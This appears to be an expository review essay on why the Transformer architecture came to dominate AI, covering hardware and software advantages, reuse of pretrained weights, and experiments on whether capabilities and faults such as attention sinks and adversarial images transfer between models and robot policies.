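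Processing a whole training sequence in a few parallel rounds makes the Transformer efficient to train, but any architecture that does this has to give up some kinds of step-by-step computation. Merrill and colleagues argue that the Transformer gives up more than it needs to, because layers such as DeltaNet can keep track of changes and still train almost as efficiently in parallel. How much a design gains from parallel training depends on the chips and software that run it.

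## Historical and economic evidence: hardware, software and reused weights

The Transformer could have spread without being the best learner, because it ran fast on chips that laboratories already owned, programmers then made it faster, and developers who reused its trained weights also adopted its architecture. The historical record shows when each of these advantages appeared and who had reasons to pursue it, but not which designs would have succeeded on different chips.

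### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) introduced the term in its title for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. An idea that runs quickly gets more experiments and more people working on its weaknesses, so it can pull ahead of one that started out equally good.

Neural networks lost this lottery for decades. By 1989 researchers had convolutional networks and backpropagation, the method that calculates how to adjust each weight. But ordinary processors were slow at multiplying large matrices, because all the data had to pass through a narrow channel from memory. Graphics processors (GPUs), designed for video games and animation, perform many simple operations at once, and in the 2000s researchers began training networks on them. Hooker notes that Google used 16,000 processor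 cores in 2012 to train a network that recognized cats, and that a year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

Software mattered too, because until the mid-1990s most AI researchers worked in LISP or Prolog, languages that suited logical rules but made neural networks awkward to write.

More specialized chips can make unusual ideas harder to pursue. Capsule networks, a proposed alternative to ordinary convolutional networks, ran reasonably well on standard processors but very slowly on GPUs and on Google's TPUs, which are optimized for matrix multiplication. Hooker estimates that developing a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years. The investment pays off only if people use the chip for the same purpose for more than three years, so chip designers favour models that already have many users.

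Hooker's examples mostly predate the Transformer's dominance, and she concedes that it is hard to determine whether an idea would have succeeded on other hardware. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) extends the argument to generative AI, warning that developers may concentrate on Transformers and neglect text diffusion, which refines many words at once. This is a weak example, because text diffusion models are usually Transformers themselves and differ mainly in how they generate text. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can also influence hardware, because writing algorithms for hardware that is not yet common can help create a market for it.

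### Reading 1,000 tokens at once

An LSTM computes each state from the previous one, so it needs 1,000 sequential steps to read 1,000 tokens. During training, a Transformer layer has the vectors for all 1,000 tokens at once, so it can stack them into a matrix with 1,000 rows and multiply this by its weights in a single operation. The attention scores are another matrix product, QKᵀ, with a million entries.

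A layer's 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix takes up 33.6 megabytes at 16 bits per weight. Nvidia's H200 GPU takes about 7 microseconds to read the matrix from its main memory, but only 0.03 microseconds to do the arithmetic for one token. If the GPU reloads the matrix at every step, a recurrent network takes 7 milliseconds to process 1,000 tokens, and the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. A Transformer layer loads the matrix once for all 1,000 tokens and finishes the same arithmetic in about 34 microseconds, roughly 200 times faster.

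Training on many texts together narrows this gap. With 200 texts in a batch, a recurrent network uses each loaded weight 200 times, which in principle keeps the chip busy. But large laboratories divide each batch among many chips. A batch of 4 million tokens holds about 1,000 texts of 4,096 tokens, so on 1,000 chips each chip gets one text, and the recurrent network again uses each loaded weight for only one token at a time. Vaswani and colleagues also noted in 2017 that limited memory restricts how many texts fit in a batch.

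The advantage applies to training and processing prompts. When a Transformer generates text, it too produces one token at a time and needs all its weights for each one, so companies process many users' requests together to keep the chips busy.

Parallel training is a good explanation of why the Transformer displaced recurrent networks, but a poor one of why it displaced convolutional networks, which had run well on GPUs for years. Smith and colleagues found that convolutional networks and vision Transformers reached similar accuracy with similar chip time. In language, too, speed is only part of the explanation. Gundlach and colleagues counted operations rather than hours and found that the LSTM needed many times more than the Transformer. The Transformer's faster execution was an additional advantage.

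### Software written for attention

Attention was also inefficient at first because it produces so many scores. For a text of 8,192 tokens, each head computes 67 million. At 16 bits each, the scores of 32 heads take up 4.3 gigabytes per layer, and standard programs wrote them to the GPU's main memory and read them back several times. FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues released in 2022, avoids storing the whole table of scores by processing the keys and values in small blocks that fit in the chip's faster internal memory.

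Softmax divides by a total over all the tokens, which the program does not know until it reaches the last block, so FlashAttention keeps a running total and a running weighted sum. For example, suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0 and values of 10, 20 and 30, and the first block holds the first two. After subtracting the largest score so far, 2, the program gets exponentials of 1 and 0.368, which give a total of 1.368 and a weighted sum of 17.36. The third token adds 0.135 to the total and 4.06 to the sum. Dividing 21.42 by 1.503 gives 14.25, exactly what ordinary attention would produce. If a later block contains a larger score, the program rescales both running numbers.

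Programmers also built serving systems around the key-value cache. vLLM (2023) stores each user's cache in small blocks instead of reserving one long stretch of memory, so more users fit on a chip. In 2024 the chip company Etched wrote that every popular serving library had special code for Transformers, and that other architectures did not easily support features such as speculative decoding. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. If the large model is a Transformer, the program can undo a rejected draft by deleting the rejected tokens' keys and values. A recurrent layer has already mixed those tokens into its state, so the program has to keep a copy of the earlier state.

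Etched was selling a chip for Transformers, so it had an interest in describing them as entrenched. The Olmo team, which had no such interest, found that immature software cancelled the savings it expected from its hybrid model in reinforcement learning.

GPUs were widely used for neural networks before the Transformer was introduced in 2017, so their strengths could have influenced its initial adoption. FlashAttention and vLLM appeared after the Transformer had become the leading design in language and was spreading through vision, so they can't explain why developers first chose it, though they can help explain why developers kept using it.

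### Chips built for one architecture

In June 2024 Etched announced Sohu, a chip that would run only Transformers. The company argued that most of a GPU is devoted to flexibility, and that a chip with a fixed design could use far more of its area to multiply matrices. It estimated that the circuits for this use 2.7 billion of the 80 billion transistors in Nvidia's H100, or about 3%. Etched claimed that eight Sohu chips would replace 160 H100s. It also admitted that "our chips will be useless" if a new architecture replaced the Transformer.

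Etched then changed its plans. *Inference chip startup Etched raises $700M more at $21B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the company now makes chips that support a variety of architectures. Its first rack went to the trading firm Jane Street in July 2026. In a press release the following month, Etched (2026) said its machines were already running "non-transformer designs". Sohu apparently never reached customers in the form Etched first described.

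Another company, Taalas, has gone further and wired a single Transformer, Llama 3.1 8B, into a chip called the HC1. Taalas offers it through a chatbot demonstration and an online service, and claims it generates 17,000 tokens per second for each user, nearly ten times the previous best. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* describes the HC1 as a technology demonstrator. A chip that runs only a Transformer is therefore in use, but on a small scale. Such chips also risk becoming outdated, since Llama 3.1 was already a year and a half old when Taalas announced the HC1 in February 2026.

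OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, is less narrow. OpenAI describes it as a design for running current and future language models, not a general-purpose accelerator. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* concludes from OpenAI's patents that the chip, like Google's TPUs, uses a systolic array, a grid of multipliers that hold the model's weights in place while data flow past them. Such a grid speeds up any large matrix product, including those in a hybrid's recurrent layers. The chips' designers have thus committed more to matrix multiplication than to softmax attention.

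Jalapeño also doesn't restrict which architectures OpenAI can train. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that OpenAI expected only a limited number of systems in 2026, and that the chip is not designed for training, which leaves the company dependent on Nvidia and others. Developers have to train a new architecture before serving it, and they can still train it on GPUs, which run almost any program.

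### Starting from trained weights

A team building a robot controller usually starts from a pretrained model because it cannot collect comparable data itself. OpenVLA, the robot policy based on Llama 2, allows a rough estimate of the saving, because the developers of both models published their training time on the same type of GPU, Nvidia's A100. The costs below assume a rental price of $2 per hour:

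| Stage | GPU hours | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pretraining Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters | 184,320 | $369,000 |
| Training OpenVLA from Llama 2 | 21,500 | $43,000 |
| Adapting OpenVLA to a new task | 10–15 | $20–30 |

Starting from random weights and repeating the first two stages would have taken nearly ten times as many GPU hours as OpenVLA's own training. That figure excludes failed experiments and the training of the image encoders, which OpenVLA also reused. The saving has probably grown since. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, compared with 2 trillion for Llama 2. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model took about ten times as much computation to train as the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

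The gap in data is even wider. OpenVLA was trained on about 970,000 robot demonstrations. At ten tokens of instruction each, those demonstrations would contain about 10 million tokens of language, or about 1/200,000 of the text used to train Llama 2. No robotics laboratory could close that gap by recording more demonstrations. A computer-use agent may need no further training if its developers connect an existing vision-language model to a harness.

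These savings discourage teams from changing the architecture. Suppose a researcher finds a backbone that halves the robot training OpenVLA needs, from 21,500 GPU hours to 10,750. Pretraining the new backbone would still take about 184,000 GPU hours, so some 17 projects would have to use it before the savings matched the compute spent on pretraining. A robotics team therefore has good reason to keep a design that is worse for robots if someone else has already pretrained it.

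Reusing pretrained weights is a strong explanation for the Transformer's spread among robot and computer-use agents since RT-2, but it explains much less of the earlier spread. The first Vision Transformers, the Decision Transformer and GTrXL all started from random weights, so their developers reused only the design. Reuse also cannot explain why the developers of the language models chose a Transformer in the first place. It spreads whatever design the base model has, so robot policies built on Qwen3.5 acquired recurrent layers.

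### How recurrent layers caught up

If hardware had locked developers into the Transformer, rivals would have stayed slow. Instead, researchers redesigned them to suit the chips.

The original Mamba (2023) could process a training text in parallel, but not as large matrix products. This was a serious handicap. The matrix units of an A100 perform 312 trillion operations per second, while its ordinary arithmetic units manage about 19 trillion. Mamba's designers, Albert Gu and Tri Dao, removed the obstacle in Mamba-2 (2024) by simplifying how the memory fades. In each head, a single number aₜ now shrinks the whole state S before the layer adds the new token's key and value:

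Sₜ = aₜSₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ

The program can then cut the text into blocks. Within a block, it computes what the tokens contribute to one another's outputs as

Y = (L ⊙ QKᵀ)V

where Lᵢⱼ is the product of the fading factors from token j + 1 to token i, and is 0 if j comes after i. This is causal attention with fading factors in place of softmax, and it consists almost entirely of matrix products. The program adds the contribution of earlier blocks through the state, which it passes from one block to the next. With blocks of 100 tokens, a text of 1,000 tokens needs 10 dependent steps instead of 1,000. Dao and Gu reported that the new core layer ran two to eight times as fast as Mamba's.

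Mamba-2 is evidence against lock-in to the Transformer, but it is also a good example of Hooker's argument. Its designers gave up some flexibility to suit the GPU by making every entry of a head's state fade at the same rate. An LSTM cannot be adapted in the same way because its update is nonlinear. Some recurrent networks still suit GPUs better than others, and the less suited ones include some that are better at tracking changes.

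Hybrids spread soon after the hardware problem eased. AI21 Labs released Jamba, one of the first large hybrids, in March 2024. By early December 2026, hybrids made up 22% of the models in Raschka's gallery. A new architecture does not always require a new pretraining run, because developers can convert a trained Transformer. In 2024, a group that included Dao turned Llama models into Mamba hybrids by reusing the attention layers' matrices and training further.

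Leading laboratories are also funding research on architecture. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, a co-author of "Attention Is All You Need" and co-lead of Google's Gemini models, left to head architecture research at OpenAI. *Transformer之父离开谷歌，奥特曼等了他十年* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, presents the move as part of a search for the Transformer's successor. It cites a Google DeepMind paper arguing that Transformers are poor at maintaining a changing internal state. The appointment shows that OpenAI values architecture research, but Shazeer's group might just as well improve the Transformer as replace it.

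The same article gives reasons for caution about rapid change. Shazeer has said that an improvement in a small model may disappear at the largest scale, that ideas which work separately may not work together, and that the biggest training run is in effect a single experiment. In 2024, Etched similarly predicted that new architectures would become much riskier to test as the cost of training runs grew from $1 billion to $100 billion. Replacing three in four attention layers is less risky than replacing the whole design, which may be one reason hybrids have done better commercially than models with no attention.

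### The structural monoculture argument

In *The Giant Hippocampus*, Seol (2026) argues that AI has become a "structural monoculture". In the human brain, areas with different functions differ in their layers and cell types, while AI developers apply the same Transformer to text, images and sound. Seol attributes this to GPUs, which made the Transformer cheap and convenient, and thinks researchers have mistaken that convenience for a discovery about intelligence. Seol compares the Transformer to the hippocampus, a brain structure involved in memory, and proposes combining it with separate modules for vision, hearing and control, each with its own structure.

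Part of this argument holds up. Seol rightly rejects the idea that mixture-of-experts models are structurally diverse, because their experts are normally copies of one feed-forward design with different weights. A Transformer with such experts added is still a Transformer by either definition. Seol is also right that convolutional networks have useful assumptions about images built in, whereas Vision Transformers lack them and need more data to compensate.

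However, the hardware explanation fits Seol's own main example badly. The essay praises the convolutional network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The network's developers trained it on GPUs. The same chips that supposedly led developers to the Transformer had first made convolutional networks successful, so something else must explain the switch. A better candidate is the convenience of using the same components for images and text.

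Designs also still vary. Some language models are hybrids rather than pure transformers, and many robots combine a vision-language model, an action expert and a fast low-level controller. Such robots are already partway to the modular system Seol recommends.

The differences between brain areas that Seol cites show that specialized structure can work, but not that an artificial network needs it. Seol accepts that anatomy does not reveal which computation a brain area performs, and that different materials can carry out the same function. Brains also evolved under tight energy limits, as Seol mentions, and they learn differently from networks trained on GPUs.

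Seol also warns that a monoculture spreads defects, citing research on systems that inherit flaws from a common base model. But systems inherit such flaws through shared weights, so this research provides little evidence about Transformers that share only an architecture.

The hardest claim to test is that GPUs led researchers to neglect better designs. Seol's candidates include networks for event-driven chips such as Intel's Loihi, which compute only when a signal arrives. Seol does not claim that these chips currently outperform GPUs on large models. Supporters can argue that the chips have received a tiny fraction of the investment that GPUs have, and no historical record can show what equal investment would have produced. Comparing architectures at equal numbers of operations removes the chips' speed from the result, but the Transformer still benefits from years of tuning. Large laboratories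 have begun to give similar attention to hybrids, but not to event-driven networks.

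## Transfer experiments: do capabilities carry over between domains?

A capability transfers when training in one domain improves performance in another. To learn why it transferred, researchers need controls that remove one possible cause at a time. For example, if a robot policy improves when it starts from a language model's weights, they should compare it with the same network trained on the same robot data from random weights. Experiments with such controls have traced several gains to shared weights or shared data, but none to a shared design alone.

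### Language weights in a frozen network

Lu, Grover and colleagues ran an influential early test of transfer in *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines* (2021). They froze the attention and feed-forward layers of GPT-2, which had learned only from text. For each new task, they trained only the input and output layers, the position information and the normalization settings. The tasks included calculation, image classification and predicting how proteins fold. The frozen network did about as well as networks trained entirely on the new task, so Lu and colleagues suggested that attention layers trained on language might be useful for computation in general.

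The result depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, point out that the original study used a rate of 0.001 for almost every task. This is just below the point where the accuracy of fully trainable networks collapses. Rothermel and colleagues tried rates from 0.000001 to 0.01, chose the best one for each network on separate validation data, and ran each test three times. The percentages of correct answers were:

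| Layers trained | Starting weights | ListOps | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, pixel by pixel |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mainly input and output | Random | 38.9 | 98.0 | 61.8 | 44.2 |
| Mainly input and output | Language | 46.1 | 98.5 | 66.3 | 54.7 |
| All | Random | 57.6 | 98.7 | 77.8 | 62.0 |
| All | Language | 56.3 | 99.0 | 77.7 | 67.8 |

ListOps contains nested calculations on lists of digits, MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains small photographs. All four networks have the same architecture, so the table separates its effect from that of the weights. Freezing the layers lowered accuracy on every task. When all layers could learn, starting from language weights raised accuracy by 5.8 points on the pixel-by-pixel photographs and 0.3 on MNIST, but did not help on the other two tasks.

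The frozen network with random weights comes closest of the four to testing the design alone. It classified 62% of the CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing. However, its input and output layers were trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, and no part of it was trained on another domain. It also did worst of the four on every task.

*Prior-Fitted and Frozen Scorers for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2026) reports better results for random weights. Its scorer rates how well different kinds of data belong together, as in CLIP's training. A frozen Transformer with random weights was a competitive scorer on three of four datasets but much weaker on the fourth, UKB, where training the scorer on synthetic data beforehand helped. An untrained Transformer can therefore provide a useful fixed calculation, but how useful depends heavily on the data.

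### Wikipedia, random symbols and simulated robots

Reid and colleagues tested transfer from language to control in *Can Wikipedia Help Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2022). They took Transformers pretrained to predict text and trained them further as Decision Transformers on recordings of Atari games and simulated robots. These models scored higher and learned three to six times faster than an ordinary Decision Transformer, which starts from random weights. Pretraining on sequences of pixels instead of text made the results worse, which seemed to show that language was special.

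*Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) replaced Wikipedia with sequences from a Markov chain, in which each symbol depends only on the one before it. The researchers drew random probabilities for what would follow each of 100 symbols, generated long sequences from them, and trained the network to predict the next symbol. They then trained it on 12 sets of recordings from simulated robots, with 20 random seeds for each:

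| Pretraining | Updates during pretraining | Average score |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 67.7 |
| Wikipedia | 80,000 | 69.9 |
| Markov chain | 20,000 | 73.6 |

Pretraining on the Markov chain worked better than pretraining on Wikipedia and took about 3% of the computation. The average fell to 71.8 when each symbol depended on the previous five, and to 72.4 when the vocabulary grew from 100 symbols to 100,000. Even symbols drawn independently with equal probability worked better than Wikipedia, although the only thing to learn from them is that every symbol is equally likely.

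The synthetic control therefore shows that the gain did not require grammar, meaning, a large vocabulary or long-range structure. Reusing weights may still have helped, because every pretrained network started from weights shaped by earlier training. Pretraining may simply move the weights into a range from which the network learns faster.

This benefit isn't specific to Transformers either. The same researchers also raised the scores of CQL, a value-based method, by pretraining its feed-forward network on synthetic sequences of states and actions. These experiments involved simulated bodies that receive no instructions, so knowledge of language had little chance to help. By contrast, a robot told to pick up the extinct animal has to know which toy is a dinosaur, and it can't learn that from random symbols.

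### Gato's 604 tasks

Gato used a single network with 1.2 billion parameters for 604 tasks. Reed and colleagues report that it reached at least half of the expert's score on 450 of them. This shows that one network can learn many tasks, but a test of transfer also has to compare it with networks trained on fewer tasks.

They made such a comparison with a smaller, 364-million-parameter version. They held out four tasks, pretrained copies on different parts of the remaining data, and then gave each copy a few demonstrations of a held-out task. Pretraining on all the remaining data helped the network learn to swing up a simulated pole. It did not help with the Atari game Boxing, possibly because the game's images look so different from the rest of the data.

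Tests on a real robot arm also gave mixed results. When stacking blocks of unfamiliar shapes, Gato succeeded in 50.2% of attempts and a specialist policy in 49.0%, so training on hundreds of other tasks made little difference. The researchers then recorded 500 demonstrations of a new task, stacking a blue block on a green one. After training on these, Gato succeeded in 60% of attempts, while a policy trained from scratch on the same demonstrations succeeded once in 200 attempts. Reusing Gato's weights helped greatly, but Gato had already learned to stack other blocks with that arm.

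Sharing one network among so many tasks also weakened its performance on Atari games. Gato matched or beat the average human score on 23 of them, whereas a network of the same size trained only on Atari beat that score on 44. The other tasks may have taken up capacity that the games needed, or the games may have made up too small a share of Gato's training.

### From web data to robots

RT-2 provides a much clearer test of whether knowledge from the web can help a robot. Brohan and colleagues trained versions of one vision-language model on the same robot data, then measured success with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings:

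| Parameters | Starting weights | Data in the final training | Success |
|---|---|---|---:|
| 5 billion | Random | Robot | 9% |
| 5 billion | Vision-language model | Robot | 42% |
| 5 billion | Vision-language model | Robot and web | 44% |
| 55 billion | Vision-language model | Robot | 52% |
| 55 billion | Vision-language model | Robot and web | 63% |

The first two versions share an architecture and robot data, so the 33-point difference comes from the starting weights. Continuing to train on web data alongside robot data added 2 points to the smaller model and 11 to the larger one, probably by keeping the models from forgetting what they had learned from the web.

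The pretrained weights helped the robot choose better what to reach for but did not teach it new movements. RT-2 could, for example, move an object to a picture of a particular celebrity, but its physical skills were limited to those in the robot demonstrations. The model was also difficult to run on a robot. According to Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, the largest version needed four AI chips outside the robot and produced only one to three commands per second.

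### From one robot to another

The Open X-Embodiment collaboration tested whether robots benefit from one another's recordings. In 2023 it pooled more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot, trained new versions of RT-1 and RT-2 on part of the collection, called RT-1-X and RT-2-X, and ran about 3,600 trials on six robots. In laboratories with small datasets, RT-1-X succeeded about 50% more often on average than the laboratories' own policies. An RT-1 trained only on each laboratory's own recordings did no better than those policies, and since it has the same architecture as RT-1-X, the improvement came from the added data.

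Where a laboratory already had a large dataset, RT-1-X, which was trained on pooled data, did worse than an RT-1 trained on that laboratory's dataset alone, apparently because the network was too small to fit all the pooled data. RT-2-X, with 55 billion parameters, did better than both.

The collaboration also tested Google's robot on skills that appeared in another robot's recordings but not in its own, such as placing an object between two others. RT-2 succeeded in 27.3% of these trials and RT-2-X in 75.8%. Removing the other robot's recordings from the training data lowered RT-2-X's success rate to 42.8%, so much of the gain came from those recordings. Pretraining also mattered, since a 5-billion-parameter version scored 44.4% when it started from a vision-language model and 0% when it started from random weights.

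Later systems learn from even more varied sources. Physical Intelligence trained π0.5 to tidy unfamiliar homes. About 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots supplied only 2.4% of the examples in its first stage of training, and the rest came from other robots, web data and other tasks. Removing the recordings from other kinds of robot, or those from many different homes, substantially lowered π0.5's performance. Removing the web data had little effect on most household tasks but made the robot worse at finding unfamiliar objects named in an instruction.

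Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that Gemini Robotics 1.5 could transfer whole tasks between different robot bodies. Tasks demonstrated only on ALOHA 2, a two-armed table-top robot, also worked on the humanoid Apollo and on a pair of Franka arms. The company trained one model on data from all three robots, using a method called Motion Transfer. In its comparisons, the full system did better than versions trained on one robot alone or on all the robots without Motion Transfer.

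### From people to robots

Videos of people are much easier to collect than robot demonstrations, but human hands differ from grippers. In December 2025, Physical Intelligence reported fine-tuning π0.5 on a mixture of robot recordings and videos from cameras people wore while working. The control was the same model fine-tuned on the robot recordings alone.

In one test, the robot demonstrations showed eggs going into cartons in no particular order, while the human videos showed people sorting them by colour. Adding the videos raised the share of eggs the robot put in the right carton from 57%, little better than chance, to 78%. In another test, people filmed themselves tidying spices in a kitchen that was missing from the robot data, and adding those videos raised the robot's score there from 32% to 71%.

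These gains depended on varied pretraining. When the team started from weights trained on fewer robots, scenes and tasks, the human videos helped little or not at all. After more varied pretraining, the network represented human hands and robot grippers more similarly. Since every version compared had a shared architecture, that alone was not enough to make the videos useful.

### General language models as robot controllers

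General language models can also control robots without any training by the user. In 2024, Kwon and colleagues reported that GPT-4 could generate a robot gripper's movements without such training, with help from separate vision models. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes ten simulated household and industrial tasks in which each model controlled a Unitree G1 humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The model worked inside a coding-agent harness, so it could examine camera images and write and run programs to move the robot.

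Before each test, the model practiced for five episodes in different rooms and could save notes and code. It then faced ten new scenes, starting each with only those files. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 test episodes, compared with 43 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 41 for GPT-6.2 Sol. Astra succeeded every time at playing melodies on a toy piano, adding on an abacus, and fitting parts onto a cart. Every model could walk the robot to a goal. But the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

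A model's tools affect how much of the robot control it has to do itself. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version, through a narrow interface on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for two-armed robots. At each turn, the model received three camera images, the remaining step budget, the robot's position and a text history. It could give up or specify a target position, orientation and opening width for one or both grippers. Ordinary software then calculated the joint angles and planned a path.

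To lift a cup by 10 centimetres, the language model only had to raise one coordinate, and the software moved the arm's six joints. The interface had no ready-made commands for grasping or placing and no trained robot policy, so any skill in choosing movements had to come from the model.

GPT-6 Astra averaged a 22.5% success rate over 2,100 trials. The best of 40 published robot policies scored 19.3%, and π0.5 scored 6.9%. Zhang and colleagues took those policies' scores from a public leaderboard, and the policies had not received the written task descriptions that Astra did. Two other language models, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-Flash, used the same interface and succeeded in 0.9% and 1.9% of attempts, so the interface alone did not produce Astra's result.

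Astra averaged 31% on open-ended tasks, compared with 2% for the best robot policy overall, but only 4% on precision tasks, where that policy averaged 17%. Astra often identified what to do but got a height, an angle or the timing of a movement wrong. This resembles the transfer in RT-2, where web training helped more with recognizing the goal than with physical skill.

Tests on physical robots show the same rapid improvement between models. The robotics company XDOF gave a two-armed robot 16 tasks, each repeated 30 times. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts and GPT-6.2 Astra in 41.2%, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The newer model tied a knot and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had previously done in XDOF's tests.

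### Did these models learn robotics from text and code?

OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed enough about their training data to show how much of this ability is transfer. If their models were trained on many robot recordings, good robot control would be less surprising. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, which runs a leaderboard of robot policies, offers indirect evidence for and against transfer.

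Among 21 language models, those with higher coding scores generally controlled robots better (rank correlation 0.81). Transfer from coding could explain this, since many of these models control robots by writing programs. However, newer models also tend to be better at many things, so the correlation does not establish the cause.

GPT-6.2 Astra was far better at controlling robots than its coding scores predicted. Its rating was 382 points above the trend for older models, which multiplies its odds of outscoring a rival by about nine. General intelligence scores did not explain the gap either. Playground believes that laboratories are fine-tuning their models for robot use, but has no direct evidence of this. The gap could also come from training in other spatial skills. Williams notes that GPT-6 Astra was unusually good at building 3D models of houses and machine parts.

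A cleaner test can add data without changing the weights. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), researchers gave the model a benchmark's robot demonstrations, from which it wrote a package of notes, reference movements and code. On four humanoid tasks, this package raised success from 70.8% to 90.8%. The gain came from the data, because the weights and design were the same in both conditions. It was smaller on tasks that were less like the demonstrations.

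Zhang and colleagues found no such benefit when they gave Astra one recorded demonstration in each of 340 trials. Its overall success rate was slightly lower than in matching trials without a demonstration. One demonstration may be too few, or the model may need time to turn examples into reusable programs.

These models remain much slower than ordinary robot policies. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) reports that 30 seconds of humanoid movement required 250 calls to the model, averaging 40 seconds each. The simulator had to pause during these calls, which took nearly three hours in total. The team used pretrained controllers for whole-body movement. Anthropic found that its models mostly failed when they controlled joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller.

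### Which gains depend on weights, data or design

The transfer from web data to RT-2 depended on reusing pretrained weights. With the same architecture and robot data, starting from random weights instead reduced success from 42% to 9%. In principle, developers could train a new network from scratch on both the web and robot data, but that would repeat the pretraining.

Pooling recordings can help without weights from a language model, as RT-1-X showed, if the network is large enough. The human-video experiments needed both shared data and suitable pretrained weights. Astra's weights stayed fixed, so its gain from demonstrations came from data alone, but only an already capable model could use those data.

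No experiment has shown that a shared architecture alone makes a learned capability transfer. A skill cannot pass between two Transformers that start from different random weights and learn from separate data. A shared architecture can still make transfer easier, because developers can put text, images and actions in one sequence and reuse the layers that process them. To measure that advantage, researchers would need to give several architectures the same web pretraining and the same robot data, then compare how much the pretraining helped each one. The synthetic-data experiments come closest to this comparison, and in them a feed-forward network also benefited from pretraining.

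## Transfer experiments: do failures carry over between systems?

Two systems can have the same fault because they share a design, weights or data, or because one reads the other's output. At least one fault, the attention sink, comes from the design. Most other faults researchers have traced between systems spread through trained weights, training data or messages.

### Attention sinks

Softmax gives every attention head weights that add up to one, even if no token in the sequence is useful to it. Suppose a head detects opening brackets, and a text of 1,000 tokens contains none. If every token scores 0, each gets a weight of 0.001, and the head adds an average of the whole text to the running vector. If the first token scores 10 instead, it gets 96% of the weight. If that token's value is also close to zero, the head adds almost nothing. Researchers call a token that collects surplus weight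 an attention sink.

*Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gu and colleagues found the first token receives more than 30% of the attention in over 90% of heads in several language models. This pattern, called an attention sink, may be partly useful. Barbero and colleagues argue that it keeps some heads nearly inactive, which slows the mixing of information between tokens in deep models.

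Vision Transformers have a related problem. Darcet and colleagues found that these networks perform internal calculations in image patches that hold little information, which produces abnormally large vectors there. Adding registers, extra tokens that represent no part of the image, removes these artifacts. The reused patches only partly resemble sinks in language models, because they take part in the network's calculations, while a sink contributes little to the output.

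*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) tested the softmax explanation by adding a gate that multiplies the output of attention by factors that depend on the current token. The gate lets a head contribute almost nothing without a sink. The paper compared models of 1.7 billion parameters with and without gates, using identical settings and 3.5 trillion training tokens. The gated model had no attention sink, and neither did a gated mixture-of-experts model. This is good evidence that the sink comes from the architecture, although the gates had to be close to zero much of the time to remove it.

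### A sink in a robot policy

*VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026) reported that the first and last planned actions in a robot policy receive unusually high attention, and called them "radial action sinks". Zheng and colleagues checked this in π0.5, which plans 50 actions at a time, on five simulated household tasks. The two end actions together received 5.4% of the attention on actions, compared with the 4% they would get from equal shares. Their values were of normal size and the excess attention came from the rotary position embeddings, so they did not behave like the sinks in language models.

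The token that marks the beginning of the sequence, before the images and the instruction, was a better match. In one layer it received 78% of the attention, while all the image tokens together received 1%. Its value was also much smaller than theirs. Replacing this value with the one from a different scene barely changed the robot's actions, so the token supplied roughly the same value every time. Setting the value to zero raised successes from 107 to 140 out of 250, and a second run showed a gain of 6 percentage points. Zheng and colleagues report this gain for only one trained version of π0.5 and do not identify its cause.

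The VLM backbone computes this token's key and value. Inside the backbone, the token's vector had an entry more than 1,000 times the typical size, and other researchers associate such large entries with sinks. The robot policy may therefore have inherited its sink from PaliGemma's weights. To show that the design alone produces sinks in robot policies, researchers would have to find them in a policy trained from random weights.

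### Misleading images within and across families

Small changes to a picture can make a classifier name the wrong object. Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, tested whether images altered to mislead one network also mislead others. For each pair of networks, they took 1,000 images that both classified correctly, altered them to mislead one network, and counted how many the other got wrong. Besides Vision Transformers and ResNets, they tested Big Transfer (BiT) models, which are convolutional networks pretrained on very large image collections, as Vision Transformers are. The shares of ImageNet pictures that misled the second network included:

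| Images altered to mislead | Vision Transformer ViT-B/16 | ResNet-152 | BiT-152x4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Vision Transformer ViT-L/16 | 90.9% | 40.8% | 26.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.8% | 86.7% | 24.4% |
| BiT-50x1 | 9.8% | 18.7% | 24.9% |

Transfer was highest between two Vision Transformers and between two ResNets. But a broadly shared design did not guarantee high transfer, since images altered for one BiT model misled the other only a quarter of the time. Details such as input size also mattered. Images altered for a version of ViT-L/16 that takes 512-pixel pictures instead of 224-pixel ones misled ViT-B/16 only 28% of the time.

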